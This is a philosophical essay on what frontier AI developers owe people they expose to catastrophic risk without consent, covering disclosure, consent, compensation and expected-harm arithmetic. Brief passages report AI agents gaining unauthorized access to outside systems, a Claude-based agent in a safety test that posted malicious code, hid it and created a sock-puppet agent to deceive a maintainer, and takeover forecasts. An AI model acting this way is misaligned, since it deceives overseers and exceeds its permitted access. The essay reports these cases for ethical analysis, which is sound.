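# Informing People Put at Risk by Frontier AI Without Their Consent

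## The people at risk and the question of what they are owed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including systems that a company has built but not released. A system is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term this way. The companies that train frontier systems, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several firms in China.

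Two kinds of catastrophe are at issue. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computer systems a society depends on. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and the people responsible for it cannot stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of Bengio and colleagues' review that some experts call it implausible.

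Several frontier AI developers have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Most of the people who would suffer it have no dealings with these companies, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the danger. The question is what the companies owe them: information, a say in the decision, payment, or some combination.

### The people a developer affects

Investors get the most formal warning. American rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic published on October 26, 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic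 incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other parties' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

All of this concerns share value. Anthropic wrote that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, gave the usual reason for requiring such disclosures, which is that people should understand the risks before they invest. Investors can decline to buy if they find the danger too great, and those who do buy can hope for a return that makes up for it.

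Employees of AI developers earn salaries, often hold shares, and can leave. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public post calling for a pause in development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that after a resignation at Anthropic that month, a colleague of the departing researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Employees can form such estimates from what they see at work every day and decide whether the job is worth it.

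Users get a service with terms of use and some documentation, and they can stop using it. They are a minority of humanity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. They thought that fewer than one person in ten used AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

A risk-bearer is anyone outside the company whom its AI could harm. Users and outside investors are included, but most risk-bearers have no contract with the developer. Someone who has never opened a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a terrorist engineered with a model's help. Economists call this kind of harm to a third party an externality, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the idea to classify AI risks. A risk has "externalized" reach if its effects extend beyond those directly involved.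 Oddly, Chin classes the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as internalized, although most victims would have had no part in making the weapon.

People who bear the risk without a contract may get neither information nor payment. Anyone can download Anthropic's prospectus, and California requires the largest developers to publish safety documents on their websites. But a person who is not buying shares has no investment decision to make with the prospectus and no return to expect.

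The same person can belong to several groups. A teacher may plan lessons with a chatbot, own shares in a developer through a pension fund, and live in a city that a weapon made with another developer's model could reach. An Anthropic engineer is an insider at Anthropic but bears the risks of OpenAI's models like any other member of the public. What people receive in one role does not determine what a company owes them in another. The teacher pays for help with lesson plans, for example, so that help is not compensation for the risk of dying in an epidemic.

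### Risk, disclosure, consent and compensation

A risk, in the everyday sense, is a chance of harm. Safety engineers distinguish it from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. In Chin's account of biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, and harm follows only if somebody uses it to make and release a pathogen. The same capabilities could also be used for medical research.

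A risk imposition is an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else. Disclosure is telling people about a risk, which does not require asking their permission. A person gives informed consent when they are competent, understand what they are permitting, are able to refuse, and agree voluntarily. Collective consent is permission that a group gives through a procedure, such as a vote, that binds even those who disagree. Compensation is payment. People can receive it before any harm, for bearing a risk whether or not harm follows, or afterward, if the risk has injured them.

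Imposing a risk on someone is different from disclosing it, getting her consent to it, or compensating her for it. Suppose a man stores crates of fireworks in a shed beside his neighbour's fence. He has raised the chance that her house burns down, so he imposes a risk on her even if she never learns of it and nothing ever catches fire. If he tells her and keeps the crates anyway, he has disclosed the risk but has neither obtained her consent nor compensated her. Suppose instead that she is a retired firefighter who saw him carry the crates in, knew exactly what they were, and told him she didn't mind. Then he has her consent, though he disclosed nothing and paid nothing. If he keeps quiet, the shed explodes, and his insurer pays for the repairs, she gets compensation for a risk she neither knew about nor accepted. A forecaster who warns her that a lightning storm could burn down her house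 discloses a risk that nobody imposed.

With AI, too, a developer does not get people's permission by publishing an alarming document, and a government would not tell them what to expect by making developers pay for damage.

Catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or damage on a vast scale, up to human extinction. Where the lower limit lies depends on who draws it. In the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators set a numerical floor: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

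- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. This is easy to miss in summaries such as LAist's *Scared of artificial intelligence?*, which described the cyberattack case in terms of killing more than 50 people.

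Chin uses the same phrase for harm on the order of several million deaths, tens of thousands of times California's floor, or for severe disruption of the global order. The difference affects what anyone could owe. An accident just above the floor would resemble a plane crash or a chemical plant explosion, which courts and insurers have long experience handling, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

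### What developers and researchers say about the danger

Warnings about the upper end of that range now come from people who run or oversee the companies. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

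He used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems are in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), which quotes the opening lecture at length, also reports an estimate that the chance of takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

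Christiano has given other figures for different questions. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The two numbers are compatible, since a system could have that power and not use it. All of his figures are one researcher's judgement, and there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

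More modest evidence comes from a UK AI Security Institute test, described by Christiano, in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code on a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. Field (2026) reported the episode in *'Sock puppets'*, along with Hinton's admission that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

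Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told it that people "could lose control of the future to AI". Both quotations appear in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

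Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should train only models for which they can make a strong case that humans will stay in control. He also said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). His standard is demanding for his own company, OpenAI. Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, puts the risk for a single year at 10%.

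Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to build new global institutions to constrain it. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

### The charge that the warnings are strategic

Some critics of the industry distrust the warnings because they think the companies profit from them. Kayser-Bril (2026) argued this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making. He began with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research whenever scientists found harm. Other industries copied them. He pointed out that even nuclear power companies always played down the danger of their reactors, whereas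 AI executives advertise the danger of their products.

On his account, the advertising has two uses. It makes existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small beside the end of civilization, and it suggests that only the makers of these systems can control them. He relies on the timing to support this. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act, some executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. By September, the President of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising its voluntary rules. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

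Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026, in a story that ABC News carried. She said that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares and wanted to help write the rules. In reply, Anthropic said that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

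Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings were convenient for the companies, but not that anyone planned them. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed what worked than that they made a secret agreement. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. He was writing in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents, during an internal test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although a break-in at one company is far less serious than extinction, it makes his claim that the companies rely more on *Terminator* than on facts harder to defend.

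Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger seriously, made the opposite accusation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic, one of the industry's leading firms, mentioned existential risk only briefly and played it down "quite a lot" in order to look like a normal company. Within the same year, another critic accused the industry of exaggerating the danger.

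Developers owe people something whether they believe their own warnings or are exaggerating, but what they owe differs. If a company believes its warnings, by its own estimate it is raising the chance that strangers will die. It owes those strangers an account of what it knows and why it carries on, and perhaps much more. If it is exaggerating, there may be little risk to consent to or compensate for, but it has frightened people and drawn lawmakers' attention away from other harms, and it owes them a correction. California's legislators addressed both overstating and understating the risk when they barred developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

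A company can also be sincere and wrong. An honest warning, an inflated one and a mistaken one may be worded identically, so outsiders need the test results, incident records and internal estimates behind them to tell them apart. Developers hold most of that evidence.

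## When imposing a risk on someone wrongs them

A developer whose work makes a catastrophe more likely imposes a risk on everyone the catastrophe could reach. This does not necessarily wrong them, because people endanger each other all the time. Anyone who drives past a house slightly raises the chance that its owner will die, and hardly anybody objects. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) discusses a pair of cases that make it puzzling which risks wrong people. In the first, a man drives in the country every Sunday purely for pleasure, and each drive gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the second, the man instead plays Russian roulette on Jones for pleasure, using a gun with a million chambers and a single bullet. Many people would permit the drive and forbid the game, even though Jones faces the same odds and the man gets the same pleasure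 in both.

### Nozick's question about small probabilities

The puzzle is hardest for people who think that morality rests on rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued from natural rights, which people hold whether or not any government recognises them. Killing someone violates such a right, and Nozick asked how small a chance of killing someone would violate it too. If any chance would, nobody may drive, dig a mine or run a train, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

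Nozick considered a threshold of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) above which an act would violate someone's rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to violate rights, it is hard to see why an expected harm could be too small, and Nozick could find no principled place for the threshold.

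He also considered sorting activities by their value. A society might allow trains and mines because they are useful, and ban compulsory Russian roulette because it is not, even if all of them put a passer-by in equal danger. But in a state of nature, where people live without a government, nobody has the authority to make that judgement. Frontier AI raises the same difficulty across borders. A government can weigh the benefits and dangers for its own citizens, but no authority does so for everyone a model could harm.

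### McCarthy's Risk Thesis

McCarthy tried to show that a believer in rights can answer Nozick. He starts from what he calls the Risk Thesis, that everyone has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on them. If rights were absolute, this one would forbid almost everything we do, so he argues that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. Suppose your neighbour suddenly needs a little of a drug to save his life while you are away, and you have plenty of it. He may take what he needs, but he still infringes your property right, so he owes you compensation.

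McCarthy draws on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson to explain when infringing a right is permissible. The good it does must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds the right, probably by a lot. Your neighbour may not take the drug for a small pleasure, or if you need it to stay alive yourself. Some burdens may be too heavy for any amount of good to outweigh.

The remaining step is to measure the burden of bearing a risk. McCarthy multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. A 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm counts as 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. A 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm also counts as 1 unit, as does a 1-unit harm that is certain to happen. If someone faces a 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm and a 0.1 chance of a 20-unit harm, and cannot suffer both, her burden is 1 + 2 = 3 units.

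A risk therefore needs a greater good to justify it when the harm is worse or more likely. A Sunday drive imposes so small a burden on others that the driver's pleasure is enough. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. No benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent, except in special cases such as self-defence.

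This explains the driving case but not the roulette case, since Jones's burden and the man's pleasure are the same in both. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference. The roulette player means to endanger Jones, whereas the driver foresees the danger to Jones but doesn't intend it.

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives a good counterexample. Somebody offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour at very long odds. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but that hardly makes his playing more acceptable. Yet making the same slice in a working toaster would also have imposed a tiny risk on his neighbour, from a house fire.

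Smith thinks the difference lies in how normal the bad outcome would be. If the neighbour died from the roulette, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If he died because of the toaster, people would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring and why nobody had put out the fire. Smith concludes that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death, however low the probability, when death would be a fairly normal result of the act.

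### Thresholds and payments

To avoid forbidding almost every action, many people would prefer to say that we have a right only against risks above some threshold. That would permit driving, but it would also permit a man to play Russian roulette on his neighbour if his gun had enough chambers to bring the risk below the threshold.

A threshold also gives strange results when a small risk falls on many people. McCarthy imagines a man with a noxious chemical who does not want to pay for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he dumps it in a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two risks, he infringes a right only by using the pond. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river. If the million risks are independent, the chance that at least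 one person dies is a little under two in three.

McCarthy proposes instead that the man at the river slightly infringes the rights of a million people, and that these infringements add up to a strong reason against pouring. This implies that everyone who drives or makes toast infringes rights too. Smith finds it jarring that a wish for toast could outweigh a right. McCarthy accepts the implication, and suspects that people don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough.

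Another way to avoid paralysis is to let people impose risks as long as they pay. McCarthy's theory includes a duty to pay, which the driver could meet in two ways. He could pay Jones a little for every drive, or he could guarantee to compensate Jones fully if he is hurt and pay nothing otherwise. McCarthy thinks the guarantee is usually better because it is much easier to run. With a one-in-10,000 risk, payment is due in one of every 10,000 cases on average, and nobody has to work out the odds beforehand.

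A guarantee of compensation is worth little if the victim dies or the guarantor cannot afford to pay. A driver with no savings or insurance cannot keep such a guarantee, and if he may not drive until he can, then people who cannot afford insurance are again kept from ordinary activities. Nozick saw that banning all uninsured risks would fit poorly with a free society, but he also asked why some people should bear the harms of other people's freedom. For risks of death, he thought the next best option might be to pay everyone exposed. That is the only kind of payment a developer could make for a risk of extinction.

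### Fair exchange and justification to each person

In practice, drivers let the people they pass drive past them in turn, rather than paying them for the risk. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bases his proposal on this kind of exchange. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right has exceptions. People may expose someone to a risk if she and they all belong to a fair arrangement for taking risks that leaves her better off. The risks and benefits exchanged can be of different kinds. For example, someone who never drives still eats food that arrives by lorry. Roulette fails Hansson's test because Jones gains nothing from living in a society where people play it.

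Charles Fried had earlier suggested something similar, a pool of normal risks in which each person accepts danger from others in return for permission to endanger them. Nozick pointed out that the pool is unfair to children, because a child killed by a driver has never had the benefit of driving.

An exchange between AI developers and the rest of the world would be far more lopsided. A farmer who has never used a chatbot imposes no risk of extinction on OpenAI's staff. She may still benefit from AI, for instance through a new medicine, and under Hansson's view that benefit could count. But the developer would need some reason to think that she will benefit and that her share is fair. This is hard to show at present because AI use is low across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

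Contractualists ask whether an act can be justified to each person individually. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version of this view. Contractualists refuse to add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one, so they would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects before the act (ex ante) or by how people fare in the outcome (ex post).

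*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

A contractualist who compares outcomes chooses the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. One who compares prospects chooses the riskier vaccine, because it gives each child a higher expected score. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, that score is 9.99 with the riskier vaccine and 8 with the paralysing one. The doctors could tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they had given that child the best chances.

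Rüger thinks contractualists should resist this claim, though a developer might hope to make it about AI. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy ones, where flying glass will disfigure all 25 people and lower each one's quality of life from 10 to 9.5.

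If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds say you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Anyone who judges by each hostage's prospects must now let him shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside. Rüger sees no reason why the opacity should matter, since that shot kills someone in both cases and the only difference is whether you know who it is.

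*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* describes a related charge, the callousness objection. Someone who looks only at prospects struggles to explain why a victim should be compensated for her injury and not just for the risk. The paper therefore favours judging by outcomes.

### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies these questions to AI using a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so of course you say no.

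Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, which it had not yet done when he wrote. He points out three differences:

- Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe from a new model.
- Far more is at stake than four lives and five minutes.
- The taxi driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

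Häggström believes that each of these gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. His point about asking is strong, but the stakes are less one-sided, because a model's possible benefits are also far greater than five minutes saved. The taxi case is persuasive largely because the benefit is trivial, and it would feel different if one of the passengers were bleeding to death.

Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but this does not show that the release was permissible, just as a safe landing would not excuse the taxi driver. McCarthy, too, judges an act by the consequences people could expect when they chose it. Häggström gives the example of the first atomic test in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but still wrote in their report that further work on the question was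 "highly desirable". The test went ahead, although the people who ran it did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

No action is entirely free of risk, so Häggström looks for an acceptable level. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not think the calculation settles the matter. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd results, as in Pascal's wager, where the faintest chance of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh everything else. If the sum included the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live on Earth in the future, one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates, the answer would rise from 8,000 to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even crossing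 the street could look forbidden, since it might set off some chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström prefers to argue from the people alive now.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2%. A 2% chance of extinction exposes each person alive to twice the risk of the taxi driver's jump, and it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A 0.1% chance would amount to eight million expected deaths. Häggström gives no figure for his own parameter but puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

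He also warns against applying the parameter to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, a company could say the same about GPT-6, and its competitors could say it about their own models. With 35 independent releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of surviving all of them is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49.3%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

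Real releases are not independent. If every model were safe or unsafe for the same reason, surviving the first would be good evidence about the rest, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But later models are more capable, so the risk may grow with each release. In either case, people learn little from a limit on a single release unless someone also tracks the total, which a developer that counts only its own models does not do.

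### A one-in-a-million chance of dying alone or with everyone else

Suppose a passing car gives Jones a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a new AI system gives him the same chance of dying in the extinction of humanity. Most people would still say that the AI developer does something much worse than the driver.

Contractualists have surprising trouble explaining this. If they judge a risk by each person's prospects, Jones's complaint about his own death is the same in both cases, and none of the other eight billion people has a stronger one. Contractualists also refuse to add complaints together. Jones can complain that the AI might also kill his children and destroy everything he has worked for, which makes his complaint stronger, but nowhere near billions of times stronger.

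Looking at outcomes may be worse. In the vaccine case, the argument against the riskier vaccine started from the near certainty that some child would die. A contractualist who reasons this way could end up stricter about traffic than about a one-in-a-million gamble with extinction, because some people will almost certainly die on the roads this year, while the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody.

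McCarthy's account can do better. The driver infringes one man's right, with 0.000001 expected deaths, while the developer infringes the rights of eight billion people, with 8,000 expected deaths. If infringements add up, as they seem to in the river case, the developer needs a vastly greater good to justify imposing the risk. McCarthy admits that philosophers who believe in rights have no settled account of how infringements add up.

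Even adding up everyone's individual risks fails to distinguish a gamble with extinction from many separate risks. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, perhaps from a mildly toxic food additive. About 8,000 people will die and humanity will carry on. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, so anyone who judges by that number alone must treat the two as equally bad.

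Hansson makes the same criticism of expected utility, the rule of choosing whatever has the best probability-weighted result. If every death counts equally, someone following the rule cannot prefer a one-in-1,000 chance of one death to a one-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because the expected tolls are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths. A cautious person might well prefer the first risk to avoid the larger disaster.

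Anyone who thinks the gamble with extinction is worse than the poisoned food needs a reason other than the number of deaths, such as the loss of all future generations or a special reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Contractualists of the kind Rüger describes cannot appeal to the value of humanity's future as such, because they count only reasons that belong to individual people. But preferring the gamble is not obviously mad, since the food is almost certain to kill thousands of people and the gamble will most likely kill nobody.

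Hansson's idea of fair exchange explains the difference between the developer and the driver in another way. Jones has a stake in a system that allows driving, because he drives or at least depends on people who do, but he has no comparable stake in a system that allows gambles with extinction. The same would be true if the gamble endangered only his village, so fair exchange explains why the risk may be unfair to him but not why extinction is so much worse.

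On Smith's account, whether building an AI system wrongs the people it puts at risk depends on whether a catastrophe would be a normal result of building it. He thinks that fences and penalties around a river could make a poisoning abnormal even if its probability stayed the same, and a developer's safeguards might likewise make a catastrophe abnormal. A developer who thought disaster would require several unlikely failures at once could use this defence, but one who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, as some AI executives do, could not.

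### The case for imposing the risk

The people who bear the risk may also benefit. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because humanity faces many other dangers even if nobody builds advanced AI, and AI might save it from some of them. Suppose that AI adds two percentage points to the chance of extinction this century but removes three points of risk from pandemics and nuclear war. Everyone's prospects improve, and the expected number of deaths falls by 80 million. McCarthy would find no net burden here. A contractualist who judges by people's prospects might even say that developers ought to build the AI. Even Nozick, as Smith notes, left open the possibility of infringing rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

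This is the best argument the developers have, and it depends on figures that nobody can measure. It also has to hold for each person. A woman with an incurable cancer might accept an extra 2% risk of death for a good chance that AI finds a cure in time. Her healthy granddaughter has much more to lose and can wait. In the vaccine example every child faced the same odds, so one choice was best for all. Frick's principle, as Rüger states it, applies only when an option is better for everyone than every alternative. One alternative to building AI quickly is to build it more slowly, which might bring most of the benefits at less risk.

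The risk to others has to be weighed against developers' own freedom to act. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, but that people also have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because otherwise nobody could lead a normal life. This is a strong argument against banning cars, on which most people depend. It is a weaker argument against banning frontier AI training, which only a handful of companies do, although their customers would also lose something. Nozick thought that a factory's neighbours could forbid a very risky process without compensating the owner.

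Developers also say that if they stop, somebody else will build the same thing, perhaps less carefully. If that is true, a careful company adds little to the total risk and may even reduce it. Häggström replies that people reason this way when each gains by ignoring a common danger, and all end up worse off. He notes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought it safer to build the technology itself, so more companies ended up competing to build it. A developer that relies on this argument should at least support rules that would stop everyone at once, since such rules would remove its reason for continuing.

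Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that the risk is small before they release a model. But people can agree about the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to take it. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, objects that McCarthy multiplies harm by probability in the same way for everybody, and so ignores a cautious person's reluctance to gamble. Similarly, a developer that adopted Aaronson's 2% would be applying his personal attitude to risk to eight billion other people.

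McCarthy thinks someone who is about to infringe a right should normally ask permission first, even if the balance of benefits would make the infringement permissible without it. He makes an exception where asking would be unduly difficult, as it often is when a risk falls on a very large number of people.

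## Whether the public can consent to a risk

A developer that wanted to follow McCarthy's advice to ask permission first would need to know what counts as permission. Doctors and medical researchers have worked this out in detail for individual patients, but their answer is much harder to apply to a risk that falls on everyone at once.

### The conditions of consent in medicine

Informed consent in medicine requires the doctor to disclose information and the patient to be competent, understand it and agree voluntarily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Without the patient's consent, a substantial intervention is normally impermissible even if it would do her good, so she can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends.

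Frontier AI endangers many people who are not competent to consent to the risk, such as small children and people with severe dementia. In medicine, a parent or another proxy decides for them, and proxies could in principle do the same for risks from AI.

There are three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires her to disclose what doctors conventionally disclose. The reasonable person standard requires her to disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard what the particular patient would find pertinent. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard, reasoning that patients should decide what is pertinent to them. A developer that told the public only what other developers tell it would be following the professional standard.

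Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but this alone does not make consent impossible. A volunteer in an early drug trial can validly agree to the risk of side effects that nobody has discovered yet. Someone could likewise accept an AI risk of unknown size if the developer admitted that it was unknown. That consent would not be valid if the developer had withheld alarming test results.

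Understanding is harder to achieve. Participants in drug trials often overestimate the benefits and fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo, even after a researcher has explained it in plain language. Eight billion people would presumably understand an explanation of loss of control even less well. Some philosophers reply that consent can be valid if a person knows she understands poorly and agrees anyway, but a developer could rely on this only for the people who do agree.

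The last condition, voluntariness, is the hardest to meet. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, and a research participant can leave a trial even after signing the consent form. But a woman who refuses the risk of an engineered epidemic faces the same danger as a neighbour who accepts it. Unless her refusal can stop the project, it does not protect her, however well the risk is explained.

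A developer might answer that people often consent without a decent alternative. A dying patient validly agrees to take the only drug that could save her, however unpleasant it is. On one view, her consent counts because the doctor did not take away her other options, whereas a robber who demands "your money or your life" takes away his victim's. A developer that calls advanced AI inevitable claims to be in the doctor's position, but it is helping to create the situation it says people must accept.

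### Hansson's argument from the veto

In 2006, Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent cannot be carried over from medicine to engineering, land-use planning or business. His argument has four main premises:

1. A company that seeks consent has to know whose consent it needs, and for most projects nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group.
2. Informed consent gives each person a veto, as it does a patient.
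3. If everyone affected has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead.
4. If they have no veto, what they give is not informed consent.

Hansson's reason for the fourth premise, which Häggström quotes, is that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson concluded that the concept does not apply to a company's dealings with the public, though it may apply to individual customers and employees.

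Some arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose that a factory would affect 10,000 people, and that each of them independently has a 0.999 probability of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. On average, ten people refuse. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's probability of refusing would have to be as low as 1 in 14,400. If all eight billion people on Earth had a 0.999 probability of agreeing to a new AI system, about eight million would refuse.

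Real neighbours talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent. A good public meeting might persuade all ten objectors, or it might lead other neighbours to join them. A veto also gives people a reason to hold out for money, even if they don't object to the factory.

The first premise is weaker for human extinction than for a factory, since everyone belongs to the affected group. It is stronger for smaller catastrophes. For example, nobody could list in advance the patients who would die if a cyberattack shut down their hospitals.

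One could also accept the third premise and say that a single person should be able to stop a project that might kill everyone. But other people could then claim vetoes too. A man with a fatal disease might say that a law slowing AI raises his chance of dying before anyone finds a cure, and that he does not consent to it. If his veto counts, nobody can pass the law, so to deny him one we need a reason why building AI requires everyone's consent and preventing it does not. One plausible reason is that the developer would be creating a danger, whereas the legislators would only be withholding a possible rescue. But people who think that delay will lead to deaths will not find this obvious.

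The objection Hansson considered most important was that asking for consent invites the public only to accept or reject a finished proposal. He thought people should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. For example, a developer that asked the world to approve its next model would not be asking whether people preferred a slower schedule or a less capable system.

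### Consent to engineering, nuclear waste and geoengineering

The philosopher Jukka Varelius agreed that a veto is often inappropriate in collective decisions, but denied that this rules out collective informed consent. He proposed that each person's power over a decision should depend on what she has at stake. If a dam would flood one family's farm and slightly lower the electricity bills of a nearby town, the family should have much more say than any household in the town, and perhaps a veto.

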